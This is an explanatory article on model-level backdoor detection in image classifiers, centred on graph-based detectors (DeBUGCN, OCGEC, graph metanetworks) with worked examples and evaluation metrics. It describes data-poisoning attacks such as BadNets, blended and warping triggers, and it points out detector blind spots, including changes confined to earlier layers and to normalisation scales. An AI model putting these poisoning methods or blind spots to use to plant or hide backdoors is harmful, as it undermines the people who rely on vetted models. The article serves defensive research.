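# Detecting backdoored neural networks with graph convolutional networks

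## Backdoored networks, model-level detection and graph convolution

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its user expects on all other inputs. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might classify every sign correctly, except that it labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. Ordinary testing does not find the backdoor because only the attacker knows the trigger.

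A neural network consists of layers of simple units (neurons). Each connection between two neurons has a weight, a number that training adjusts. The trained network is therefore a kind of graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. One way to look for backdoors is to give this graph to a second network that can process graphs, and have it classify the first network as clean or backdoored. *DeBUGCN* (Vartak, Hossain and Oates, 2025) does this with a graph convolutional network (GCN), and OCGEC, a detector from 2023, uses a related graph neural network.

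### How a backdoor gets into a network

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make its outputs match the labels of the training examples as closely as possible, so anyone who can change the examples can change what the network learns. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a simple attack that exploits this. The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy, gives the copies a label of the attacker's choosing, and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds more or less as usual. The network learns the ordinary task from the original images, and learns from the stamped copies to give the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears, regardless of the rest of the image.

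Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor. They also planted a backdoor that raised every digit by one, so that a 3 with the trigger was read as a 4. This network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and gave more than 99% of images with the trigger the attacker's label. The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks read more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near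 their office, the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. An attacker wants a high rate without changing accuracy on clean inputs, because a user will reject a network that performs badly. Neither goal requires much poisoned data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an attack success rate above 90% after adding around 50 poisoned images to a face recognition set of about 600,000.

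Triggers differ in how they change the image. The BadNets trigger overwrites a fixed patch with a set pattern. The Blended trigger of Chen and colleagues mixes a whole picture $k$, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the input $x$ to give $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. A small $\alpha$ keeps the picture faint. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly, always in the same way, instead of adding a pattern, and people find the warp hard to notice.

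Some evidence suggests that a backdoor leaves a trace inside the network. In the first layer of the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters, small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across the image, whose only function seemed to be recognising the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic sign networks, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues had the trigger, however, so they could compare the network's behaviour with and without it. A defender has to find the trace without knowing the trigger, and the two examples suggest that the trace can be in different layers in different networks.

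### What the user of a network can check

Training a large network takes expensive hardware and a lot of data, so many people use networks that someone else has trained. Gu and colleagues describe two common arrangements, in which a user either sends a network design to a training service and receives the trained weights, or downloads a trained network from a public repository and adapts it. In the second arrangement, the user often never sees the training data. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme concentrated on inspecting finished networks because organisations take networks from vendors and open repositories and can see little or nothing of the training data and process.

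Measuring accuracy on held-out images does not reveal a backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained to classify American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user adapting it might. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network adapted from an American one without a backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

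In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) sort backdoor detection methods by what they examine. Data-level detection examines a training set for poisoned examples. Input-level detection checks whether a single input will activate a backdoor. One such method, STRIP, superimposes other images on the input and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which tends to happen when the input contains a trigger. Model-level detection classifies a whole trained network (the suspect network) as clean or backdoored.

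Someone who has downloaded a network usually cannot use data-level detection. It would also miss attackers who edit the weights directly without touching the training data, which Reese and colleagues list as a separate route. Input-level detection remains possible, but it works only once the network is in service, so it cannot show beforehand whether the network is safe to use. Model-level detection needs no poisoned data or triggered input, but the defender must recognise a backdoor without having seen it operate.

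### Searching for the trigger, or learning from other networks

One family of model-level methods, called trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. The best-known example is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. For each label, an optimiser searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly all clean images to that label. The patch for an ordinary label has to be large, since it must hide or outweigh what is in the picture. A small patch is enough for the backdoor's target label, because the attacker has already trained a shortcut into the network. To find a label whose patch is unusually small, *Neural Cleanse* takes the patch's distance from the median patch size, divides it by the typical distance from the median (with a scaling constant), and flags the label if the result exceeds 2. All six of the backdoored networks tested scored above 3, and all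 the matching clean ones scored below 2.

The method needs a set of clean images, and its running time grows with the number of labels. For a face recognition network with 1,283 labels, the full search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues cut this by three quarters by abandoning unpromising labels early. A more basic problem is that the method assumes the trigger is small. A Blended trigger covers the whole image, and a WaNet trigger isn't a patch at all. Results vary even with small patches. When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, it separated clean from backdoored networks well on handwritten digits but did little better than guessing on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Their CIFAR-10 networks were only about 61% accurate on clean images, so the poor result may partly reflect weak networks, which could have large shortcuts even without a backdoor.

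Another family of methods trains a detector to tell backdoored networks from clean ones, without searching for the trigger. The defender first trains many networks of both kinds, and this labelled set is called a model collection, or model zoo. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for each of four image datasets, half of them with backdoors. They then learned a few artificial test images together with a classifier that takes a network's outputs on those images as input. Checking a new network takes only a few forward passes and no clean data. The detector did well on networks with triggers absent from its training collection, though all the triggers were small patches.

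Xu and colleagues use the same basic idea in Meta Neural Trojan Detection, but try harder to cover unknown attacks. They choose each trigger's position, shape, strength and target label at random, and train 2,048 backdoored networks and 2,048 clean ones for each task. The detector sends ten learned inputs to the suspect network and classifies the outputs, so it does not need the weights. It performed well on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. Xu and colleagues also tried training the detector on clean networks alone and flagging any network that looked unusual. This was nearly perfect on some electricity tests but no better than guessing on some other tests, including digits with a blended trigger, and they do not explain why. Training on backdoored networks as well seems to have given the detector information that it often could not get from clean networks alone.

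Each check takes little computation, but somebody must first train hundreds or thousands of networks for the detector to learn from. The suspect network must also be similar enough to these for the learned differences between clean and backdoored networks to carry over. The collection need not always be large, and Xu and colleagues report good results on two image tasks with 128 networks of each kind.

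Both Kolouri and colleagues and Xu and colleagues judge a network by its outputs. A user who has the weights can also examine them directly, without running the network. Reese and colleagues call this weight analysis, and graph-based detectors are one form of it. In the TrojAI programme, weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller networks for which the defender had a reference collection, but it was much less effective on large, complex architectures. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably more successful, especially as the networks grew, although it required heavy computation. A graph-based detector can therefore be expected to be fast but to have difficulty with large networks. Compared with other weight analysis, it adds information about which weights meet at which neuron.

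### Graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes and edges that connect pairs of nodes. In most applications, each node also has features, a short list of numbers that describe it. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and updates each node's features using those of its neighbours. This step, called message passing, usually happens several times.

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, designed the GCN to label the nodes of a single large graph when only a few labels are available, a task unrelated to backdoors. In one of their datasets, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and the features record which words appear in each paper. The network learned from 20 labelled papers in each of seven subjects and had to predict the subjects of others. Citations help because papers tend to cite work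 on the same subject.

Each layer of the network applies the rule

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table of node features at layer $l$, with one row per node and one column per feature. $H^{(0)}$ holds the initial node features.

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the adjacency matrix $A$ is 1 if an edge connects nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 if not. If an edge has a strength, that value replaces the 1. Kipf and Welling add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, to get $\tilde{A} = A + I$. This gives every node an edge to itself, called a self-loop, so that the node's own features count in its update.

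$\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix of node degrees. Its $i$-th diagonal entry, $\tilde{d}_i$, is the sum of row $i$ of $\tilde{A}$. If all edges have strength 1, this is the number of edges at node $i$, including the self-loop. The exponent $-1/2$ replaces each diagonal entry with one divided by its square root.

$W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the GCN learns and all nodes share. When the graph represents a suspect network, that network's own weights stay fixed and enter the GCN through the edges or node features. The function $\sigma$ is an activation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

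Each node $i$ sums its neighbours' features and its own, dividing those from node $j$ by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i\tilde{d}_j}$. The division stops nodes with many edges from accumulating very large values and reduces the influence of neighbours that have many edges themselves. Kipf and Welling add the self-loops before normalising because the reverse order can make values explode or vanish over many layers.

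Take a path of three nodes, with an edge from node 1 to node 2 and another from node 2 to node 3. Each node has one feature, and the starting values are 1, 0 and 0. With self-loops the degrees are 2, 3 and 2, and the calculation before any learned weights is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 0 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/3 & 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 & 1/\sqrt{6} & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ 1/\sqrt{6} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.41 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

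Node 1 keeps half of its own value, since $\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 2$. Node 2 receives $1/\sqrt{2 \times 3}$, about 0.41, from node 1. Node 3 has no edge to node 1 and stays at 0. With only one feature, $W$ is a single number. If training has set $W$ to 2, the values become 1, 0.82 and 0, and ReLU doesn't change them. If $W$ is −1, all three values are 0 after ReLU. Real applications have many features per node, and $W$ mixes them into new ones.

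A second step, again without learned weights, gives about 0.42, 0.34 and 0.17. Information from node 1 has now reached node 3 through node 2. In general, a node's features after $k$ layers depend on nodes up to $k$ edges away. If the edges in a graph of a suspect network run only between neighbouring layers, a two-layer GCN can give each neuron information from neurons at most two layers away.

### From node features to one verdict

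Kipf and Welling's network makes a prediction for every node, but a backdoor detector needs one prediction for the whole graph. It therefore merges the features of all nodes into a single vector, a step called pooling or readout. In the three-node example, pooling after the first step gives about 0.30 with the mean, about 0.91 with the sum and 0.5 with the maximum. None of these results depends on the order in which the nodes are listed. This property, called permutation invariance, matters for graphs of neural networks. A small classifier then turns the pooled vector into a score, and the detector labels the examined network as backdoored if the score is above a chosen threshold. Training adjusts the GCN's matrices and this classifier together, using graphs of networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

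*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) shows that sum pooling can preserve the full collection of node features, while mean pooling preserves only their proportions and max pooling ignores how often a value occurs. For two separate copies of the three-node path, for example, the mean is still 0.30 and the maximum still 0.5, but the sum doubles to 1.82. Some detectors of graph properties therefore use more than one kind of pooling and join the results, as *Application of Graph Neural Networks and graph descriptors for graph classification* (2022) describes.

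If a backdoor shows up in a few neurons, as in the traffic sign networks of Gu and colleagues, taking the mean can dilute it. When the feature of one node in a thousand changes by 1, the mean changes by 0.001. The maximum might register the change, but only if that node has the largest value. Summing avoids the division by the number of nodes but makes the result depend on the size of the network. Learned layers before the pooling can offset some of these problems by amplifying the features that matter, but they cannot offset all of them. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) finds that pooling can erase information about the graph that the node features still contain.

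### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is the share of all networks that a detector correctly classifies as clean or backdoored. Recall is the share of backdoored networks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. All three depend on the threshold score above which the detector flags a network. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored networks but also flags more clean ones.

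Accuracy is misleading when one class is larger than the other, because a detector can score well by always predicting the larger class. One of the collections in DeBUGCN has 160 clean networks and 273 backdoored ones. A detector that labels every network "backdoored" is right in 273 of 433 cases, which gives it an accuracy of 63% and a recall of 100%.

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Guessing gives 0.5, as does the detector that always answers "backdoored", since it gives every network the same score.

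Suppose three backdoored networks receive scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones receive 0.7 and 0.3. The backdoored network has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean network, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, recall is two thirds and accuracy is 60%. With a threshold of 0.35, recall is 100% and accuracy is 80%. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it depends only on the order of the scores.

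Universal Litmus Patterns reached an AUC of nearly 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Meta Neural Trojan Detection averaged 0.97 over its tasks. When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse with small patch triggers, it had an AUC of 0.92 on MNIST and 0.54 on CIFAR-10.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how well the AUC works when classes are very unequal. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends it because the curve does not change with the class proportions and guessing always scores 0.5. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, a study of blood tests, warns that it can mislead when the imbalance is severe. For backdoor detection, the AUC is a fair way to compare detectors across collections with different proportions of backdoored networks, but it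 does not measure how likely an alarm is to be correct. If a detector flags 90% of backdoored networks and 10% of clean ones, and 10 of every 1,000 networks in a public repository have a backdoor, it will flag 9 backdoored networks and 99 clean ones per 1,000, so only one alarm in twelve will be correct.

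## How a trained network becomes a graph and then a verdict

There are several ways to turn a trained network into a graph, and a detector can use only what its graph includes. Vartak and colleagues build DeBUGCN's graph from one or two layers of the suspect network. *OCGEC* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses all of the network's convolutional filters. Graph metanetworks, which other researchers developed to predict many properties of networks, encode nearly every parameter.

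### The final layer as a two-sided graph

An image classifier usually ends in a fully connected layer, which connects every neuron in the previous layer to every output, with one output per label. The simplest version of DeBUGCN builds its graph from this layer alone. The nodes are the neurons in the previous layer and the outputs. Each of these neurons has an edge to every output, and there are no other edges. Each edge carries the unmodified weight of its connection.

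These graphs are small. In a ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with 18 layers, the final layer for CIFAR-10 connects 512 neurons to 10 outputs, so the graph has 522 nodes and 5,120 edges. It contains less than 0.05% of the network's roughly 11.2 million parameters. Vartak and colleagues justify using only the final layer by pointing out that every classification decision has to pass through it. But the graph contains only that layer's weights, not the signals that pass through it when the network runs, so the graph stays exactly the same if an attacker changes only earlier layers.

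The weights provide values only for the edges, so Vartak and colleagues compute each node's features from the weights on its edges. The features are the mean, minimum, maximum and sum of these weights, a five-bin histogram (five counts and six bin boundaries), and the node's degree (its number of edges). A flag for the node's side and a constant 1 bring the total to 18 numbers per node. They also tried smaller sets of 5, 7 and 16 features.

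Take a final layer with three incoming neurons and two outputs, A and B, and the following weights.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Neuron 3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

Node A has a mean of 0.87, a minimum of −0.1, a maximum of 2.4, a sum of 2.6 and a degree of 3. With five bins of equal width, the boundaries run from −0.1 to 2.4 in steps of 0.5 and the counts are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The histogram shows two ordinary weights and one far from them. Node B has a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.5, neither of which is unusual. If neuron 3 responds to a trigger, its large weight would push the network towards label A whenever the trigger appears. A clean network can also have a large weight, so the classifier has to learn which patterns are typical of backdoored networks.

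Some of the features overlap. The sum is the mean multiplied by the degree, and in a fully connected layer the degree is the number of nodes on the other side. Within one architecture, the sum and degree therefore add no information beyond the mean and the side flag. Across architectures, the degree also gives the layer's width.

The graph leaves out the layer's biases, the constants the network adds to each output. It also does not record which label each output stands for, so the classifier can detect that an output has unusual weights but cannot identify its label, such as "speed limit".

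### GraphConv and the DeBUGCN classifier

Vartak and colleagues present the GCN rule of Kipf and Welling in their description of the method, but the classifier itself uses a different layer called GraphConv, which comes from Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*. In PyTorch Geometric, the software library that Vartak and colleagues use, a GraphConv layer followed by an activation computes

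$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_{ij}\,h_j\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ is the weight on the edge between $i$ and $j$. The detector learns two matrices, $W_1$ for the node's own features and $W_2$ for its neighbours' features. The Kipf-Welling rule uses a single matrix for both and divides each message by the square roots of the two nodes' degrees. A degree here is a sum of edge weights, so it can be negative when the weights have signs, and then it has no real square root. GraphConv does not divide, so it can use the suspect network's weights as they are. Vartak and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, joining a node's own message and its neighbours' messages end to end where the library adds them.

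Suppose each node in the small example has only its mean weight as a feature, and training has set $W_1$ to 1 and $W_2$ to 0.5. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 start at 0.05, −0.05 and 1.45. Node A receives

$$(-0.1)(0.05) + (0.3)(-0.05) + (2.4)(1.45) = 3.46,$$

and its new value is $0.87 + 0.5 \times 3.46 = 2.60$. Node B receives 0.755 and rises from 0.1 to 0.48. The gap between A and B has grown from 0.77 to 2.12, because the large weight counts more than once: it raises the means at both of its ends, and then it multiplies the message between them. If messages travel both ways along the edges, the three neurons end at 0.02, 0.06 and 2.52. The mean over all five nodes is 1.13. If the weight of 2.4 were 0.4, the same calculation would give 0.21.

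The classifier has three GraphConv layers, each with 64 output features per node and a ReLU. Mean pooling reduces the whole graph to 64 numbers, and a linear layer turns these into two scores, one for "clean" and one for "backdoored". Information from any incoming neuron can reach every other incoming neuron in two steps, by way of the outputs, so three layers cover the whole graph. Vartak and colleagues chose GraphConv after trying two other layers that accept edge weights, an attention-based one (GATConv) and one that collects information from several steps away at once (TAGConv). They trained the classifier on labelled clean and backdoored networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), after comparing 240 combinations of training settings.

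### Adding the first convolutional layer

A trigger is a visual pattern, so the filters that process the raw image may also contain a trace of it. Vartak and colleagues therefore add a second graph for the first convolutional layer, in one of two forms. In ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, two larger image classifiers, this layer has 64 filters, three input channels (red, green and blue) and 7 × 7 kernels, for a total of 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights.

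In the "flat" graph, each of the 64 filters is a node whose features are its 147 weights laid out in a row. Edges connect the filters in series, so filter 12 is connected to filters 11 and 13.

In the "2D" graph, each weight is a node whose only feature is the weight's value. The 49 weights that a filter applies to one colour channel form a grid that preserves their positions in the kernel. An edge between the centre cells connects each grid to the next. The graph has 192 grids and 9,408 nodes.

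The edges in these graphs differ in meaning from those in the final layer, where an edge is an actual connection of the suspect network. The order in which a network stores its filters is arbitrary. Shuffling the filters, along with the matching parts of the next layer, would not change the network's outputs, but the chain in the flat graph would then connect different filters. In the 2D graph, edges within a grid are meaningful because they follow positions in the image, but edges between grids again depend on the storage order. Three GraphConv layers also pass information only three steps, so most of the 192 grids exchange no information with each other before the pooling.

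A second stack of three GraphConv layers, with its own mean pooling, processes the convolutional graph. The linear layer receives 128 numbers, 64 from each graph. No edges connect the two graphs, and neither includes the network's middle layers, which are 48 of the 50 layers in a ResNet-50.

### OCGEC: filters as nodes

Jiang and colleagues instead assume that the user has the weights of the suspect network and a small set of clean data, but no backdoored networks to learn from. The user trains many small networks on the clean data, varying the initial weights, the learning rate and the length of training, and turns each one into a graph. The detector learns only from these clean networks, as in the clean-only variant of Meta Neural Trojan Detection.

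Each filter in every convolutional layer becomes a node, whose features are all of the filter's weights flattened into one vector. Every filter has an edge to every filter in the next layer. For example, a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters has 96 nodes and 32 × 64 = 2,048 edges. Unlike the edges in DeBUGCN's final-layer graph, these edges have no weights.

Jiang and colleagues give all nodes the same number of features, equal to the number of channels times the kernel's width and height, but this product can differ between layers. If the two layers above have 3 × 3 kernels and the image has three channels, a filter in the first layer has 27 weights and a filter in the second has 288. A detector could pad the shorter lists of weights with zeros, but the paper does not explain how OCGEC handles the difference.

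The graph that Jiang and colleagues define omits some of the model's weights and structure, although they describe the conversion as preserving all of them. They leave out normalisation layers and activation functions for simplicity, and the graph does not represent biases, skip connections or the fully connected layer that DeBUGCN relies on. They also apply OCGEC to recurrent networks for speech, but their definition covers only convolutional layers.

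A subtler loss concerns the connections. The weight that a filter applies to the output of an earlier filter is somewhere in its list of features, but nothing links this number to the edge between the two. Since the edges are all alike and every filter has an edge to all filters in the adjacent layers, all filters in one layer have exactly the same neighbours. OCGEC's graph neural network is a graph isomorphism network, the design proposed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. Each of its layers computes

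$$h_i' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_i + \sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number and MLP stands for a multilayer perceptron, a small fully connected network with learned weights. The sum is the same for every filter in a layer. Message passing therefore tells the filters of a layer apart by their own weights alone, and adds only a total for the layers on either side.

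### The masked autoencoder

OCGEC trains the graph neural network to compress and restore graphs of clean networks before it learns any boundary. An encoder turns each filter's weights into a shorter vector (32 numbers for the small image classifiers), and a decoder tries to recover the original weights. Both are graph isomorphism networks. Jiang and colleagues mask a random 75% of the nodes during this training by setting all their features to zero. The decoder has to reconstruct the masked filters from the rest of the graph, which should force the encoder to capture regularities of clean networks.

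The training minimises a scaled cosine error. For a filter with true weights $x$ and reconstruction $x'$, this is

$$\left(1 - \frac{x \cdot x'}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert}\right)^{\gamma},$$

with an exponent $\gamma$ of at least 1. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A reconstruction that points in the right direction has no error even if it is ten times too long, so this stage rewards the pattern of a filter's weights and ignores their overall size.

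The graph's structure limits what the autoencoder can learn. Two masked filters in the same layer both have features of zero and the same neighbours, so the autoencoder must reconstruct them identically. At best, the decoder can produce one typical filter per layer. The encoder may still learn useful summaries of layers, and Jiang and colleagues adjust it further in the next stage.

### A sphere around clean networks

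OCGEC gets one vector per network by averaging the encoder's output over the filters in each layer and joining the layer averages end to end. A network with four convolutional layers and 32 numbers per filter gets a vector of 128 numbers. Averaging each layer separately keeps a change in one layer from disappearing in an average over the whole network. But networks of different depths get vectors of different lengths, so a single detector cannot directly compare them.

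OCGEC then looks for the smallest sphere that contains the vectors of the clean networks, a method known as Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). With $z_i$ as the vector of clean network $i$, the objective is

$$\min_{W_E,\,c,\,R}\;\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\{0,\ \lVert z_i - c\rVert^2 - R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W_E\rVert^2 .$$

The sphere has centre $c$ and radius $R$, $k$ is the number of clean networks, and $W_E$ denotes the encoder's weights. The first term keeps the sphere small. The second penalizes only clean networks outside the sphere, and the penalty grows with the distance. The third term discourages large encoder weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

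The number $\nu$, between 0 and 1, controls how many clean networks may stay outside the sphere. Raising $R^2$ by 1 adds 1 to the first term and subtracts $1/(\nu k)$ for every network that is still outside. Growing the sphere therefore lowers the total as long as more than $\nu k$ networks are outside. With 2,048 clean networks and a $\nu$ of 0.1, the sphere stops growing when about 205 of them, or 10%, remain outside, so $\nu$ is roughly the false positive rate on the networks used for training.

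Jiang and colleagues start from the masked autoencoder's encoder and place the centre at the mean of all the vectors. In each round, they adjust the encoder to lower the objective, move the centre to the new mean, and reset the radius so that a share $1-\nu$ of the clean networks is inside the sphere. Adjusting the encoder moves the vectors, so the clean networks draw closer together as the sphere shrinks. In the extreme case, an encoder with all its weights at zero would send every network to the same point, which would make the objective zero and the detector useless. Starting from a trained encoder and stopping after at most ten rounds should help to prevent this, although neither rules it out.

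To test a suspect network, the user converts it into a graph, computes the graph's vector $z$ and calls the network backdoored if $\lVert z - c\rVert^2 > R^2$. The distance from the centre $c$ can also serve as a score for calculating the AUC. The method flags any network that differs enough from the clean ones, whether or not a backdoor caused the difference.

### The whole network as a parameter graph

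A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's parameters as input. Researchers have used metanetworks, for example, to predict how accurate a trained classifier is without running it. Two groups independently proposed representing the input network as a graph: Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, and Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*. Neither group worked on backdoors, but their encodings cover much of what DeBUGCN and OCGEC leave out.

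The parameter graph of a convolutional network has one node per channel and includes each weight only once, so its size does not depend on the size of the image. The more obvious computation graph has a node for every value the network computes and an edge for every multiplication. It becomes very large for convolutional networks because they apply the same filter at many positions. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a 2 × 2 filter with four weights contributes to about 1,024 values on a 32 × 32 image.

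Lim and colleagues draw one edge per weight, so two channels with a 7 × 7 kernel between them have 49 parallel edges, each labelled with its weight's position in the kernel. Kofinas and colleagues draw a single edge and put all the kernel's weights on it as a list, padding smaller kernels with zeros so that every list has the same length. The table compares how the designs represent the layer with 64 filters, three channels and 7 × 7 kernels, without biases.

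| Encoding | Nodes | Edges | Place of the 9,408 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBUGCN, flat | 64 | 63, in a chain | 147 on each node |
| DeBUGCN, 2D | 9,408 | Within each grid and between grid centres | 1 on each node |
| OCGEC | 64 | None within the layer | 147 on each node |
| Lim and colleagues | 67 | 9,408 | 1 on each edge |
| Kofinas and colleagues | 67 | 192 | 49 on each edge |

The 67 nodes are the three input channels and the 64 output channels. The weights are on the edges, so the graph shows which two channels each weight connects, even if someone reorders the channels.

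Kofinas and colleagues treat biases as node features. Lim and colleagues give each layer an extra bias node with an edge to every neuron. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, become edges with a fixed weight of 1.

Normalisation layers need more care. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers, rescales each channel using a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$ that the network recorded during training, along with a learned scale $g$ and shift $b$. When the trained network is in use, all of this amounts to multiplying the channel by one number and adding another:

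$$\gamma = \frac{g}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \beta = b - \gamma m,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If $g$ is 2, $s^2$ is 4, $m$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the layer multiplies the channel by 1 and subtracts 0.5. Kofinas and colleagues add a second node for each channel, with the multiplier on the edge between the two nodes and the constant on the new node. Lim and colleagues use two extra nodes per normalisation layer, with edges to all its channels. For backdoor detection, this information could matter. An attacker could strengthen a channel that responds to the trigger by raising its scale, and a graph made only of filters would not change at all.

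A graph neural network treats nodes with the same features and connections as interchangeable. Hidden neurons in the same layer can be swapped without changing what the trained network does, but swapping two inputs or two outputs does change it. Both groups therefore label the nodes, giving hidden neurons in the same layer a shared label and each input and output its own. Kofinas and colleagues also record each neuron's activation function.

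The message passing differs from GraphConv as well. In GraphConv, an edge weight stays fixed and only multiplies messages. Lim and colleagues give every edge a feature vector and update it along with the nodes:

$$v_i \leftarrow \mathrm{MLP}_2\Big(v_i,\ \sum_{j}\mathrm{MLP}_1(v_i, v_j, e_{ij})\Big), \qquad e_{ij} \leftarrow \mathrm{MLP}_3(v_i, v_j, e_{ij}).$$

Here $v_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are the features of a node and an edge. The sum includes every parallel edge between two nodes. The learned networks can combine a weight with the features at its two ends in almost any way, whereas GraphConv can only multiply. Kofinas and colleagues use similar updates but also explicitly multiply edge features by node features, because a running network multiplies weights by incoming signals. Both methods can add reversed edges so that information also flows from later layers to earlier ones.

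To get a prediction for the whole network, Lim and colleagues pool the edge features, which contain the parameters. Kofinas and colleagues instead join the features of the output nodes in their experiments on convolutional networks. Their metanetwork can also learn a few artificial inputs, run the suspect network on them, and add the resulting activations to the node features. This resembles the learned test images of Universal Litmus Patterns, except that it records the network's internal activations as well as its outputs. Without these activations, the metanetwork must use only the weights and connections to infer how the suspect network responds to inputs.

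### Pooling neurons into layers

A graph that encodes the whole network is large. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) uses a parameter graph much like that of Kofinas and colleagues, and for a ResNet-18 it has 10,125 nodes and 1,405,184 edges. (There are fewer edges than parameters because most edges carry the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel.) An ordinary graph metanetwork updates every edge in every layer and, during training, keeps all the intermediate results in memory. On a graphics processor with 64 GB, training on ResNet-18 graphs ran out of memory when the metanetwork had more than three layers. The shortest path between the two most distant nodes has 18 edges, so three layers could not carry information from one end of the ResNet-18 to the other.

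Kalogeropoulos and colleagues solve this by shrinking the graph early. They apply a single message-passing layer to the full parameter graph, while it still contains the individual weights. Then they merge all the neurons of each layer into one node and all the weights between two layers into one edge. This reduces the ResNet-18 to 43 nodes and 50 edges. It has more than 18 nodes because normalisation layers count separately. An optional further step merges the layers of each residual block, a group of layers that a skip connection bypasses, leaving 10 nodes and 9 edges.

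The method merges the features in each group by taking their mean, maximum and standard deviation, which a small learned network then combines. The maximum can preserve a change in a few neurons that the mean would dilute. None of these statistics depends on the order of the neurons. The layers within a residual block differ from one another, so the method can join their features end to end.

After the first merging, extra processing costs almost nothing. For a suspect network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, a metanetwork with $K$ layers and $w$ features per node or edge takes time proportional to

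$$L d^2 K w^2 .$$

With $k_1$ layers before the merging and $k_2$ after it, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ features, this becomes

$$L d^2 (k_1 + 1)\,w_1^2 + L\,k_2\,w_2^2 .$$

The large factor $d^2$ no longer multiplies the later layers. In practice, the memory needed for training stayed nearly constant up to 17 layers. The small graph also allows more computationally demanding methods. One version for backdoor detection replaces message passing between neighbours with a graph transformer, in which every node can exchange information with every other node in a single step. A last pooling step and a small classifier produce the verdict, as in the other designs.

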